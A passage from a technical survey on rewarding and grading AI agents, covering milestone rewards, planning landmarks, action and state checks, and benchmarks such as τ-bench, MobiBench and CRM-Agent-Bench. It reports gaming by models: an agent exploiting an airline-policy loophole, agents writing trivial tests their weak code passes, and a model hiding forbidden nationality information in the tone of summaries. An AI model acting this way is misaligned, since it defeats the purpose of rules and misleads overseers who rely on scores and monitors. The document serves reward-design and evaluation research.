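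Anthropic's advice and the two papers on procedure therefore conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic objects to steps that designers copied from their own idea of a solution, while Cao and colleagues, like Li and Shi, defend rules that the task's owner imposed. The hard cases are those in which an agent follows a rule's wording but may have defeated its purpose.

### The airline loophole

The best-known case comes from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's policy does not allow changes to flights on a basic economy ticket, the cheapest kind, and the benchmark treated refusing such requests as the correct response. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy lets every passenger change cabin and lets passengers in higher cabins change flights, so it upgraded the customer and then changed the flights. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

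Anthropic has described this behaviour in two ways. Its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the solution insightful and legitimate but concedes that such a path could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The model's system card, a report on its testing, describes the solution as a path to an outcome that the policy was meant to prevent. The card also records a variant in which the agent moves the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterwards, and a second loophole in which it cancels the ticket and books a new one.

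Anthropic generally advises grading results, but in this case the grader failed the run because the booking had changed and the expected result was no change. A program that checked each action against the written policy would have passed the run, because each action was allowed. Neither method can detect whether two permitted actions add up to something forbidden.

Whether the solution was valid depends on the purpose of the rule. If the airline bans changes so that its cheapest fare comes without flexibility, paying for a better cabin and keeping it looks like a valid route, because the customer has paid the airline's price for flexibility. If the customer then moves back down and recovers the difference, they get the flexibility for free, which looks like an exploit. Cancelling and rebooking is fine if the policy allowed that particular cancellation. But if the airline bans changes for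 another reason, such as keeping passengers on flights that are hard to fill, even paying for the better cabin and keeping it defeats the rule's purpose.

The airline should decide, since it made the rule and bears the cost. The customer gains from the loophole, and the model's developer gains from a higher score. In a benchmark the airline is fictional, so the decision falls to the company that wrote the policy, in this case Sierra. Anthropic submitted corrections, and Sierra has since adopted a broad set of outside contributors' fixes to its airline, shop and telecom tasks. On Anthropic's corrected version of the airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% instead of 70.1%. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 70% to 77.4%, so two models that had been nearly tied ended up about ten points apart. The corrections covered several kinds of fault, and it is unknown how much of the gain came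 from the loophole.

Once the owner has decided, they can simply write the decision into the policy. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out any path to a changed flight, the model stopped using the loopholes. Until the owner decides, the task is best left out of training, because rewarding a loophole would teach the agent to look for gaps in rules, and penalizing it would punish the agent for following the rules as written.

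Other disputed runs are much easier to settle. In one of Cao and colleagues' cases, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel or change a basic economy ticket. The agent correctly refused to do either or to add insurance after the fact, and offered a new booking for $186, which the policy allows. The customer agreed, but the simulated conversation ended before the agent could book, and the run passed. If the agent had made the booking, the grader would have failed it for changing the database. Princeton's *Benchmark* page reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, which Princeton has removed from a cleaned version. In some of those tasks, the answer key contradicts the policy, and an agent trained on them would learn the key's mistakes.

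### Approving steps instead of rewarding results

A more radical argument for grading the route is that unforeseen strategies are dangerous because nobody foresaw them. Its supporters favor process supervision, which trains a system on whether each step is sensible rather than on the outcome.

*The spectrum* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, gives an early statement of the view. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Ought wants AI systems to earn trust in the same way. It argues that any measure of results is only a stand-in for what people want, and that a capable enough system will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the work. It also argues that for tasks such as long-range forecasting, the results arrive too late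 to train on. Ought concedes that, by any single measure, training a whole system on results will almost always do better, and that the history of machine learning has gone this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method in *MONA* (2025). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows from it. Under MONA, an action gets only its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made before seeing what happens. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

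In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests and another if its code passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer, and penalized any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model did not mention nationality but encoded it in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

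The protection disappears if the approval depends on results. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's estimate with the outcome of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job, and the hidden signals came back.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA would probably never find a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, which top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. The method also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that prints the expected answers. They do not recommend it for current systems, where they would first try closer monitoring.

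This argument gives little support to milestones copied from a recording. MONA's overseer judges whatever step the agent proposes, so an overseer who understood the command in run C could approve it even though no annotator had used it. A milestone list credits only what the annotator did. Adding milestones to an outcome reward does not provide MONA's protection either. The ordinarily trained agents in these experiments also received rewards for individual steps, and they cheated because training still credited earlier actions for later rewards. BEACON likewise can credit an action for a milestone the agent reaches several steps later.

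## Choosing milestones that every valid route passes through

Once the task's owner has decided which steps are required, the other milestones only need to give the agent feedback before it can finish the task. They can do this without rejecting valid routes if every valid route passes through them. Researchers in automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, call such conditions landmarks and have developed methods for finding them.

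### Landmarks in automated planning

*Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2004) describes a planning task by its initial facts, its goal facts and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, facts it makes true and facts it makes false. A plan is any sequence of actions that leads from the start to a state where every goal fact holds. A fact is a landmark if every plan passes through at least one state where it is true, counting the first and last states.

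Every goal fact is therefore a landmark, and so is every fact that holds at the start, though those are less useful. One plan that avoids a fact L proves that L is not a landmark, so finding many plans that include L doesn't prove that it is one.

*The LAMA Planner* (2014) gives an example in which a box has to get from one city to another, trucks can drive only within a city, and there is one plane. "The box is at the airport" and "the box is in the plane" are both landmarks. If there are two planes, neither "the box is in plane 1" nor "the box is in plane 2" is a landmark, because a plan can use the other plane. Together they form a disjunctive landmark, which is a set of facts of which every plan makes at least one true.

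A fact that doesn't hold at the start is a landmark exactly when no plan exists after every action that makes it true is removed. Landmarks are hard to find because confirming one requires proving that this changed task has no solution. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard in general as deciding whether a plan exists at all.

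In a small environment with known rules, a computer can test whether a milestone is necessary by removing it and checking whether the goal can still be reached. *DetourBench* (2026), a benchmark of 25 simulated workflows in which agents look up records and then commit to a decision, applied this test to all 314 records and steps on the shortest solutions. In 309 cases, removing the item left no way to reach the goal. The other five had substitutes, most of which lengthened the solution by at least one action. This 98% rate is weak evidence about ordinary software, because the benchmark makes each piece of evidence a precondition for the decision. On a real website, an agent can often guess or already know what the annotator looked up.

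For larger tasks, planners simplify the problem by assuming that actions never make anything false, then look for facts that are still unavoidable. *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023) describes an algorithm that checks every fact this way. Every real plan also works in the simplified task, so any fact the method finds is a true landmark. The method can miss others, and *The More the Merrier?!* (2020) notes that most extraction algorithms find only a subset. For a reward designer, missing a landmark is better than including a false one, because the first loses some feedback while the second penalizes valid runs.

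### The landmarks of the address task

In the address task, only m4 (the new address is saved) and m5 (the customer has the notice) are landmarks, and both are parts of the goal. Run C succeeds without the other three milestones, so the task doesn't require them even though the annotated route includes them.

Whether a milestone is a landmark depends on which actions the agent has. If the agent had no command tool and the system offered no other way in, every valid run would have to open the orders page and then order 1042. Then m1 and m3 would be landmarks, and only m2 would be a habit. A designer who gives the agent a new tool therefore has to recheck the milestone list.

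The task description also has to include the owner's rules, or the search for landmarks will miss them. A required identity check becomes a landmark once the goal facts include "the customer's identity is confirmed". For a prohibition, the designer removes the forbidden action, so routes that use it no longer count as plans.

Using only landmarks can bring back much of the problem that milestones were meant to solve, because there may be few landmarks and they may come late. Run D, which filters the list, opens the order and stops, would earn no more than a run that does nothing. Suppose an untrained agent works only through the pages and has an even chance of succeeding at each of four steps: opening the orders page, finding the order, opening it and saving the address. It would reach m4 in one run out of 16, and in about 60% of groups of eight runs, none would earn a milestone reward. If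 reaching m1 were also rewarded, this would happen in only one group out of 256.

Disjunctive landmarks, which are met when any one of several conditions holds, recover some early feedback. For example, "Order 1042 is open, or the agent has sent a command that names it" is true at some point in runs A, B and C. But this landmark covers only the alternatives its designer listed, so an agent could miss it by taking a fourth valid route, such as importing a file of corrected addresses.

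Adding alternatives to a milestone's condition makes it less likely to exclude a valid route, but also less informative. Every valid run opens either the orders page or the command tool, but so does almost every failed run. A landmark is a condition that every valid run meets. To be worth rewarding, it should also be one that weak runs often fail to meet.

Good landmarks help a search. Hoffmann and colleagues used them to break tasks into smaller ones for existing planning programs. Two versions of one planner became consistently faster across eight kinds of task, and another planner became faster in about half of them, usually with slightly longer plans. *The LAMA Planner* estimates the distance to the goal by counting the landmarks a plan still has to reach, which amounts to giving equal partial credit for each. But a planner can treat landmarks as suggestions, while a milestone reward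 changes how the agent behaves.

### Keeping what several successful runs share

Live websites and phone apps don't come with a list of actions and their effects, so a designer cannot run the removal test on them. The usual substitute is to collect several successful runs, work out which of their states are equivalent, and keep what the runs have in common. In the address task, the result depends on which runs are in the collection:

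| Milestone | Run A alone | Shared by A and B | Shared by A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1: orders page open | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| m2: list filtered by customer | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| m3: order 1042 open | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| m4: new address saved | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| m5: customer has the notice | Kept | Kept | Kept |

*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) automates this method for testing agents that operate a computer through its screen. The program takes two to ten successful runs, recorded as screenshots. It first compares screenshots with quick measures of visual similarity. If these are inconclusive, it uses a language model to determine whether the difference matters, so that a changed clock doesn't count but a new error message does. The program merges equivalent screens into one graph and keeps the dominators, which are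 the screens that every path to the end must pass through. This removes a loading screen that appears in only some runs.

The method was tested on a code editor with a custom extension. Three successful runs were used to build the graph and 25 others to evaluate it. The method correctly separated all 11 passing runs from the 14 failing ones, whereas the agent's own reports of success were right 82% of the time. In the failing runs caused by a product bug, the extension was not installed, which made the test easy. A large study is still to come.

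Merging by screens can also lose a real landmark when two steps can happen in either order. Suppose run A saves the address and then notifies the customer, run B does the reverse, and both finish on the same final page. If the program merges the two save screens into one state and the two notice screens into another, the graph contains a path that combines the first step of run A with the last step of run B and never notifies the customer, as well as one that never saves the address. Neither screen is then a dominator, although the task requires both steps. A designer can avoid this by comparing which conditions each run met at any point, as in the table above, or by including in each state what the agent has already done.

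### A shared step may be a shared habit

The opposite error, requiring an unnecessary step because every collected run contains it, is more common and harder to notice. In Sharma and colleagues' worked example, the agent opens the VS Code editor and searches for text in some files. All the sample runs show the editor's main window before the search box, so the program fails a run that reaches the search box without showing the main window. This is a false rejection if the agent has found a quicker way to open the search.

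If 30% of successful runs skip a step, there is still about a 34% chance that three independent runs will all include it. With ten runs, the chance falls to about 3%. Runs by one model tend to take similar routes, so ten runs by different models and people are better evidence of whether a step is necessary than a hundred runs by one model.

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, provide some evidence about how much this matters. They studied runs by eight models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug reports and feature requests. For each of 47 tasks, they merged five successful runs into a prefix tree, in which runs share a path while their steps are equivalent and branch where they differ. The tree keeps every branch, unlike Sharma and colleagues' graph of dominators. A new run scores better if it covers more of the tree and if it proceeds sensibly from reading the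 code to editing and testing it.

When the researchers built the trees without any runs by the model they were scoring, seven of the eight models scored lower. The average change was only about 2 points out of 100, so in this setting a model's own habits gave it a small advantage. In a separate check on one task, the choice of runs accounted for 64% of the variation in the results, and the order in which they were merged accounted for the rest.

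Sahoo and colleagues call 122 of the 1,136 successful runs (10.7%) lucky passes because they scored so low. In 41 of these, the agent made only a partial fix, which passed because the tests covered too little. In another 42, the agent reached a correct fix through repeated, poorly planned attempts, so the label also includes runs that were wasteful but valid.

Another 15 runs were sound solutions that differed from the reference tree, and excluding them gives a lucky-pass rate of 9.4%. One of them, on the documentation tool Sphinx, reproduced the bug, fixed it and tested the fix, but scored 37 because it matched only 11% of the reference. So a reference merged from five runs still leaves out some valid routes.

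Keeping every branch also makes the reference very large. For one fix to the Django web framework, a single reference solution has 15 states and the merged tree has 621. No run could cover much of that, so the full tree is a poor milestone list. A simpler option is to keep the successful runs separate and score a new run against the closest one. In AgentLens, this distinguished successful from failed runs slightly better than the merged tree did (AUROC 0.805 against 0.766). However, it requires more comparisons and doesn't show where a run left the known routes.

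People can also supply the alternative routes. *DetourBench* reports that AgentBoard, a 2024 benchmark that measures progress by annotated subgoals, accepts several routes through a task instead of one fixed order. It also reports this of CORE, a 2025 benchmark that lists acceptable paths for each task and has people verify them. Such annotations show that the listed routes are acceptable, but not that the list is complete.

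*ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 249 phone tasks that older adults described in interviews. For 119 of them, in apps for payment, messaging, ride-hailing, shopping and travel, live tests would raise privacy problems or give unstable results, so the benchmark scores agents against task graphs built from human demonstrations. Unlike a recording, a graph can hold several routes, but it still contains only what the demonstrators did, and software agents may well find ways through an app that no demonstrator would try.

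A designer with a test copy of the environment can test for overlooked routes. To find out whether opening the orders page is a landmark, the designer disables the page and gives the task to several capable agents. If any agent succeeds, the page is not a landmark. If all of them fail, the page may be necessary, or the agents may have missed a way around it.

### Lists that change during training

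Another response is to update the milestone list using the agent's successful runs, as Zheng and colleagues' phone-app system ADMIRE does. GPT-4o writes and revises the lists, with instructions to keep just the essential steps and to change a list only if a new successful run shows a clearly shorter or more effective way to do the task. Each task has only one list at a time, and the agent has to meet its milestones in order.

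Zheng and colleagues compared ADMIRE's lists with fixed lists written by human annotators, who had the same written instructions as GPT-4o. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks in 20 phone apps. They also tested the models on MobileMiniWob++, a set of 92 small interface tasks outside the training domain. The table shows success rates.

| Model and benchmark | Outcome reward only | Fixed human list | Adaptive list |
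|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, AndroidWorld | 26.7% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 7B, AndroidWorld | 39.7% | 41.4% | 44.0% |
| 3B, MobileMiniWob++ | 55.6% | 55.6% | 57.6% |
| 7B, MobileMiniWob++ | 51.1% | 63.0% | 61.1% |

The paper says that adaptive lists win in every setting, but the fixed list did better for the larger model on MobileMiniWob++. On AndroidWorld, the adaptive list led by three tasks out of 116 for each model. Averaged over both benchmarks, the 7B model scored 52.6% with the adaptive list and 52.2% with the fixed one. These results suggest that adaptive lists offer a small benefit at most.

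In one task, deleting a note, the agent with the fixed list often reached the first two of the four milestones but seldom the later ones. With the adaptive list, it kept reaching all four. Zheng and colleagues explain that the agent with the fixed list had drifted away from the listed route and so earned no more milestone rewards.

Revising the list this way fixes its mismatch with the agent, but doesn't necessarily make it fair to other routes. If the new run only leaves out a step, the revision removes an incidental milestone and brings the list closer to the true landmarks. In the address task, a run that finds the order without filtering would remove m2. If the new run uses different steps, the revision may replace one route with another. After the agent discovers run C, the list might become "run the command that saves the address and sends the notice", which runs A and B both miss.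 The list would then still depend on a single route, the newest short one.

Another result fits this reading. Zheng and colleagues trained the 3B model with the final lists from the 7B model's training, without revising them further. It scored 27.6% on AndroidWorld, against 31.0% with lists revised for its own runs. If revision led towards conditions that every route needs, the 7B model's lists should have worked about as well for the 3B model as its own. The difference is only four tasks, so this is a hint at best.

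Revision also favours shorter runs, which is dangerous when the owner requires a particular step. For example, a run that changes a customer's address without checking their identity is shorter than one that checks. If the outcome check doesn't test whether identity was checked, the shorter run counts as a success, and the language model may drop the identity check as unnecessary. The designer should mark requirements as fixed and let the system revise only the rest.

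ADMIRE also can't write a list for a task until the agent has solved it once. By the end of training it had lists for 92.7% of tasks. The agent had never solved the remaining 7.3%, so it got no milestone guidance on them. Human judges gave the finished lists an average of 4.42 out of 5, but their criteria were whether the steps existed, made sense in order and had the right level of detail, so a list that excluded every route but one could still score 5.

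### Measuring progress without a list

A designer can instead measure how far the agent is from the goal. GraphGPO, a 2026 training method by Cheng and colleagues, does this using only the agent's own runs. It merges a group of attempts at one task into a graph, then credits each step according to the number of moves left between the state it reaches and a successful final state:

credit = c × γ^d

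where d is the smallest number of observed moves to success, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes credit shrink with distance, and c sets the scale.

In the address task, suppose c = 1, γ = 0.9, and each stage of a run counts as one move. The step that opens order 1042 gets a credit of 0.81 because two moves remain, saving and notifying. Run D gets this credit too, although it failed, because it reached a state that led to success in runs A and B. No annotator had to name that state as a milestone.

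The measure still gives less credit to longer valid routes, though a designer may well want the agent to prefer shorter ones. At the start, issuing run C's command leads straight to success and earns 1, while opening the orders page leaves three moves to go and earns 0.73. The method compares steps taken from the same state, so opening the page will look like a mistake whenever some run in the group used the command.

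Qian and colleagues found that distance credit often fails to distinguish between actions. Two different actions from the same state earned identical credit in 54.4% of pairs in the household simulation and 72.7% in the simulated web shop. Their method, MileGPO, therefore keeps the distance credit and adds milestones that it finds automatically. A state scores higher if runs that visit it succeed more often than the group average, if many successful runs pass through it, and if it is well connected in the graph. MileGPO also looks for traps, which are recurring states that only failed runs visit, and compares each action's success rate with those of the alternatives from the same state.

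The second part of the score still rewards shared habits. Runs A, B and D all open the orders page, and two of the three succeed, which is below the group's success rate of three in four. Opening the page therefore earns no credit for improving the odds of success. But it does earn credit for appearing in two of the three successful runs, and training on that credit could make it more common in the next group. Qian and colleagues warn that a state on a successful route does not necessarily mark progress, and they found that adding the discovered milestones without weighing their reliability could introduce noise.

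*DetourBench* replaces this estimate with an exact one. Because each of its tasks is a finite system with known rules, a program can search all the reachable states and find the minimum number of actions to success. For an unfinished run, it finds the minimum number still needed from where the agent stopped. The progress of a failed run is

P = 1 − R / L

where R is the number of actions still needed and L is the minimum from the start. Every successful run has R = 0 and so P = 1, however long its route. If a designer used P as the milestone reward, runs A, B and C would all get the same credit.

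An outcome check alone does not measure how close a failed run came to the goal. In the benchmark, 99 of 375 runs by five models failed, and 95 of these ran out of actions. The limit was one and a half times the minimum number needed. Those 95 runs stopped a median of three actions short of the goal, and 47 of them were within two. In two other failed runs, the agent made a wrong decision that it could not undo, and the benchmark does not assign these runs a distance. A reward based on P would need a separate rule for such cases.

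An exact distance assumes that the agent knows the whole system. With the command tool, the address task takes one action, both from the start and after run D has opened the order. So L and R are both 1, and run D's progress is 0. This agrees with the landmark analysis, but it doesn't help an agent that hasn't discovered the command. Without the tool, the shortest route has four moves and two remain when D stops, so D's progress is 0.5. If agents rarely find the best tool, a designer might compute the distance without it but still accept any run that uses it.

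The choice between these measures depends mostly on what the designer can compute. An exact distance requires a complete description of the states and actions, and few enough states to search. This is realistic for games, text simulations and small purpose-built workflows, but not for a live website. Distance within a group of runs requires only that a program can recognise recurring states and that at least one run succeeds. If no run succeeds, there is no successful final state to measure from, so every distance credit is zero, and the outcome reward gives no signal either. For tasks the agent has never solved, the designer has to get milestones from another source, such as an expert or a stronger model, or make the task easier until the agent first succeeds.

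## Checking what the agent did or what state it produced

Once a designer has chosen a milestone such as "order 1042 is open", a program has to detect whether a run has met it. A state check tests the condition of the environment, for example by looking for the order number on the page. An action check tests what the agent did, for example by searching the run's log for a click on that order. Both give the same answer on the annotated route but often differ on other valid routes, so a poor choice of check can bring back false rejections that a careful choice of milestones had removed.

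### How the checks work

The strictest action check is an exact match, which compares each action with the recorded one, including its target and any typed text. A similarity score gives partial credit for near matches. A required-call check only tests whether certain tool calls appear somewhere in the run.

Similarity scores need care, because two actions can look alike and have very different effects. One simple formula is

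similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of characters that the two actions share in the same order and T is their combined length. If the recorded action is "open order 1042", then "open order 1024" scores 0.93, although it opens the wrong order. "Search for 1042" scores only 0.60, although it is a valid way to find the right one. Requiring an exact match on order numbers would reject the wrong order, but it wouldn't raise the score of the search.

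A state check can query a database, a file system or a page while the agent works. A final-state check runs after the agent finishes and compares the result with a target. Either can also test for side effects, which are changes the task didn't call for, such as a new address on somebody else's order.

Suppose the address task gives one point per milestone, in any order. The recorded actions for the action checks are clicking through to the orders page, choosing the customer in the filter, clicking order 1042 in the filtered list, pressing save and pressing notify.

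| Run | Succeeds | Milestones by state checks | Milestones by action checks | Final-state check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 5 | 5 | Pass |
| B | Yes | 4 | 3 | Pass |
| C | Yes | 2 | 0 | Pass |
| D | No | 3 | 3 | Fail |

Run B never filtered the list, so it loses m2 under both kinds of check. Under action checks it also loses m3, because it opened the order from the search results instead of the filtered list. Run C pressed none of the recorded buttons, so its action score is zero.

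State checks give B and C more credit, but they still score the failed run D above the successful run C, because m1 to m3 are still habits however a program detects them. The final-state check classifies all four runs correctly but gives no partial credit.

### Matching recorded actions

Many tests of phone and web agents use recorded screens, which can't show where a different action would have led. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. At each step, the agent sees the recorded screen and a history of the recorded actions, and predicts the next action. In the paper's dataset, a click counts if it lands inside the area the annotator marked, a scroll if it goes in the recorded direction, and typed text if it matches the recorded text exactly. The test then moves on to the next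 recorded screen, whatever the agent predicted.

An action other than the recorded one is often just as good. For *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025), annotators listed the valid actions at each step of 508 phone tasks and found an average of 2.95 per step. The tasks had 8.2 steps on average. An agent that always chose a valid action, and chose the recorded one 90% of the time, would match the whole recorded route in a task of that length only 42% of the time.

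MobiBench keeps one recorded path but accepts any of the listed actions at each step. Two language models proposed candidates, 27 annotators added missing actions and removed wrong ones, and three annotators voted on each step. Im and colleagues then measured the success rate of one agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in four ways on the same set of tasks:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human judges | 32.27% |
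| State checks in live apps | 30.63% |
| One recorded action per step | 16.18% |
| Several accepted actions per step | 33.97% |

The paper reports agreement with the judges of 94.90% for the state checks, 50.15% for single recorded actions and 94.72% for several accepted actions. These figures nearly match the ratios of the overall success rates (for example, 16.18 divided by 32.27 is 50.1%). They therefore seem to show how close the totals were, and totals can be close even when the method and the judges disagree on individual runs.

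On the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens, the scores were 47.91% under MobiBench but 17.36% according to the judges. Im and colleagues explain that the recorded path is usually the shortest one and that the test returns the agent to it after every accepted action. An agent that chooses a longer valid route therefore never has to finish it. The test also cannot show whether an agent recovers from a wrong turn.

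Live state checks avoid these problems but take much more work. The checks for AndroidWorld's 116 tasks total 17,458 lines of code, about 150 per task, and their programmers had to know how each app stores its data. An app update can break a check without anyone noticing.

### Marking essential states on a recorded run

A kind of state check that takes less work starts from a recording. For *LlamaTouch* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), annotators carried out 496 phone tasks and marked the "essential states" on the screenshots. For emptying a shopping cart, they marked the message that the cart is empty and an element that identifies the cart page. The agent then works in live apps, and a program searches its run for the marked states. One task is to open Excel, installing it if necessary, and go to the login page. The installation isn't an essential state, because some phones already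 have the app.

Zhang and colleagues tested four agents, and human judges confirmed 121 successful runs. Exact matching against the recorded actions recognised none of these runs, and a looser version that allowed extra actions between the recorded ones recognised one. LlamaTouch recognised 96 (79%).

LlamaTouch also passed many failed runs. The published rates imply that it passed about 171 runs, 75 of which (44%) the judges had rejected. The paper's headline accuracy of about 95% obscures this, because only 6% of all runs succeeded, so a method that rejected every run would have scored about 94%. LlamaTouch would be risky as a training reward, because accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones in the arithmetic experiments described earlier.

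The likely reason is that agents can too easily reach the marked states without completing the task. With only approximate comparisons of screens and text, 87% of runs passed. Adding an exact check on which part of the app was open reduced this to 23%, and the full set of checks reduced it to 9%, still above the judges' 6%.

LlamaTouch checks some actions as well as states. Of its 1,379 marks, 98 require a click on a particular element, mostly because the screen showed too little to confirm the step. Zhang and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a task to delete YouTube, where an annotator might mark the click on "Uninstall" as essential. If the phone never had YouTube, the task is already complete, but a run without the click fails. Checking the list of installed apps would give the right answer.

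### Comparing the final state with a target

The best-known final-state check belongs to τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark from the section on required steps. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, define the reward as

r = r_action × r_output

r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the target and 0 otherwise, so despite its name, it doesn't compare actions. The target comes from a short list of database changes that the annotators wrote for each task, but the agent doesn't have to follow the list. The other factor, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer asked for.

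In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will settle for whichever saves more money. The agent passes if the return is the only change in the database and its messages include the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. It can look up any information along the way.

Comparing the whole database with the target also catches side effects, such as a change to a second order. But it requires each task to have only one acceptable result. Yao and colleagues wrote the customer's instructions to rule out any others, and ran each shop task more than 40 times to find remaining ambiguities. A task with several acceptable results needs a different check.

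Yao and colleagues admit that a pass may be "necessary but not sufficient", since an agent could process a return without the confirmation the policy requires. Cao and colleagues later found many violations of this kind. τ-bench can also check particular actions, but Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Matter of TASTE* that for most tasks those checks don't count towards the main reward. They also note that a final-state check doesn't measure how efficient the agent was or how well it treated the customer.

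AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, tests agents that write code to operate everyday apps. According to *ProST* (2025), it simulates nine apps, including Gmail, Amazon and Venmo, with 101 database tables and 370,000 rows of data on about 100 people. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, say its grading combines state tests with tests for collateral damage, their term for unwanted side effects.

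A side-effect test doesn't need a complete target. The designer lists what the task may change, and the program compares everything else before and after the run. In the address task, the list would contain the address on order 1042 and the record of the notice. Runs A, B and C would pass. The lucky pass from the section on audits would fail because it overwrote the address on all of the customer's orders.

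### Matching only the actions that change something

An action check can also ignore read-only actions. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Meta, tests agents on 1,120 scenarios in a simulated phone with twelve apps. Each tool is classed as read or write, depending on whether it changes anything. Annotators list the write actions a scenario needs, and the agent has to match all of them, but it can use read tools freely.

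The program compares tool names, how often the agent used each tool, and exact identifiers. A language model judges free text, such as the wording of an email. On 450 human-labelled runs, the program matched the labels 98% of the time. Its precision was 0.99, so about 1% of the runs it passed were failures, and its recall was 0.95, so it rejected about one valid run in 20. A language model judging the runs alone matched the labels 72% of the time, and almost half of the runs it passed were failures.

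This is the best agreement of any check in this section, and it came from a purpose-built environment whose designers knew which tools change the data. The method still checks actions, though, so an agent that saved an address with a typing error and then corrected it would fail for using the save tool twice instead of once. Run C would pass only if the simulated phone recorded its command as the same two write actions that the buttons produce. A designer can reduce this problem by comparing how the records changed instead of which tools changed them.

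According to Banerjee and colleagues, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard mainly measures whether a model selects the right function and fills in the right arguments, and has limited support for tasks in which the agent changes stored data.

### When the action check and the result disagree

CRM-Agent-Bench, which Salesforce released in October 2026, uses both kinds of check. It has 555 tasks in areas such as retail, payments and travel, and a language model plays the customer. Each task has its own checks on the agent's actions, their arguments and order, its replies, the resulting state, and forbidden changes. A run succeeds only if it passes every check. The sixteen tested systems succeeded on 64.32% to 83.60% of tasks.

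One case is a good argument for state checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a customer's $15.50 payment, sent the receipt, awarded 155 loyalty points and logged the transaction. When the customer asked for details that the tools hadn't returned, the agent wrongly said it had made up the results, and it later repeated the whole sequence. It had taken all the required actions in the right order, and its reply gave the right number of points. Only the state check failed, because the loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155.

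For four of the systems, Banerjee and colleagues found that grading only the replies gave success rates 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points higher than strict success, a difference of about 60 tasks. The action check alone accounts for 45 to 50 of those tasks. Action mismatch was also the most common type of failure for all sixteen systems, ranging from 54 tasks for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 157 for Nemotron Super 3 120B.

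The categories overstate how much more common action mismatch is than the other types of failure. Each failed run gets only one label, and the action check comes first, so a run that missed a required call and therefore left the database in the wrong state counts only as an action mismatch.

Banerjee and colleagues don't report how many of the mismatches were valid alternatives. Their contracts check expected actions in 529 tasks but the expected final state in only 180, so at least 349 tasks have no final-state check that could show an agent had reached the right result in another way. If all 54 of Gemini's mismatches were valid and had no other fault, its success rate would be 93.3% instead of 83.6%.

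The real number is probably much smaller, because each area has only 8 to 25 tools, which leaves few ways to issue a refund, and the check usually tolerates extra calls. Many mismatches must come from agents that promised to do something and never did it.

But at least one contract looks too narrow. A customer asks to transfer $1,000 from an account that holds $180, then corrects the amount to $50. The contract requires two calls to the tool that validates a transfer, one for each amount. An agent could look up the balance, tell the customer that $1,000 is too much, and then validate and send the $50. The final balances would be right, but the agent would fail for making only one validation call. This would be a false rejection unless the bank insists on validating transfers it already knows are impossible.

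At least 154 tasks have both an action check and a check of the expected state. Reading the runs that failed only the action check would take a few hours and give a rough rate of valid alternatives. Until someone does this, the gap of 10.5 to 11.0 points measures how often a run gave a good reply but broke the contract, and some of those runs may still have completed the task.

### Where action checks are the better choice

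Reading data doesn't change the state. If a customer asks whether an order has arrived, the database is the same whether the agent looked up the order or guessed. An identity check that the system doesn't record also leaves the state unchanged. When the owner requires such a step, the log of actions may be the only evidence that the agent took it.

Even then, checking actions alone can miss a failure. In another of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, the agent called the right tool and learned that the order had arrived, but never told the customer. It met the requirements for actions and arguments, but kept asking for a PIN until the run timed out after 19 turns.

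Prohibitions also require action checks, because a blocked attempt doesn't change the state. CRM-Agent-Bench counts a forbidden call even if the tool refuses it. An owner would want to know that an agent had tried to transfer money without permission.

Sometimes a designer can't read the state. Outsiders don't have access to a live shop's database, and a recording has no state beyond its screenshots. A list of accepted actions, as in MobiBench, is then a reasonable substitute for checking the state.

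Action matching has also worked as a training reward. Qu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on recordings from 674 Chinese phone apps. The model received one point for choosing the same type of action as the annotator and another for getting the details right, such as clicking inside the marked area. At every size of training set, training with this reward did better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the recorded answers directly. The advantage was modest on familiar apps and much larger on apps the model had never seen.

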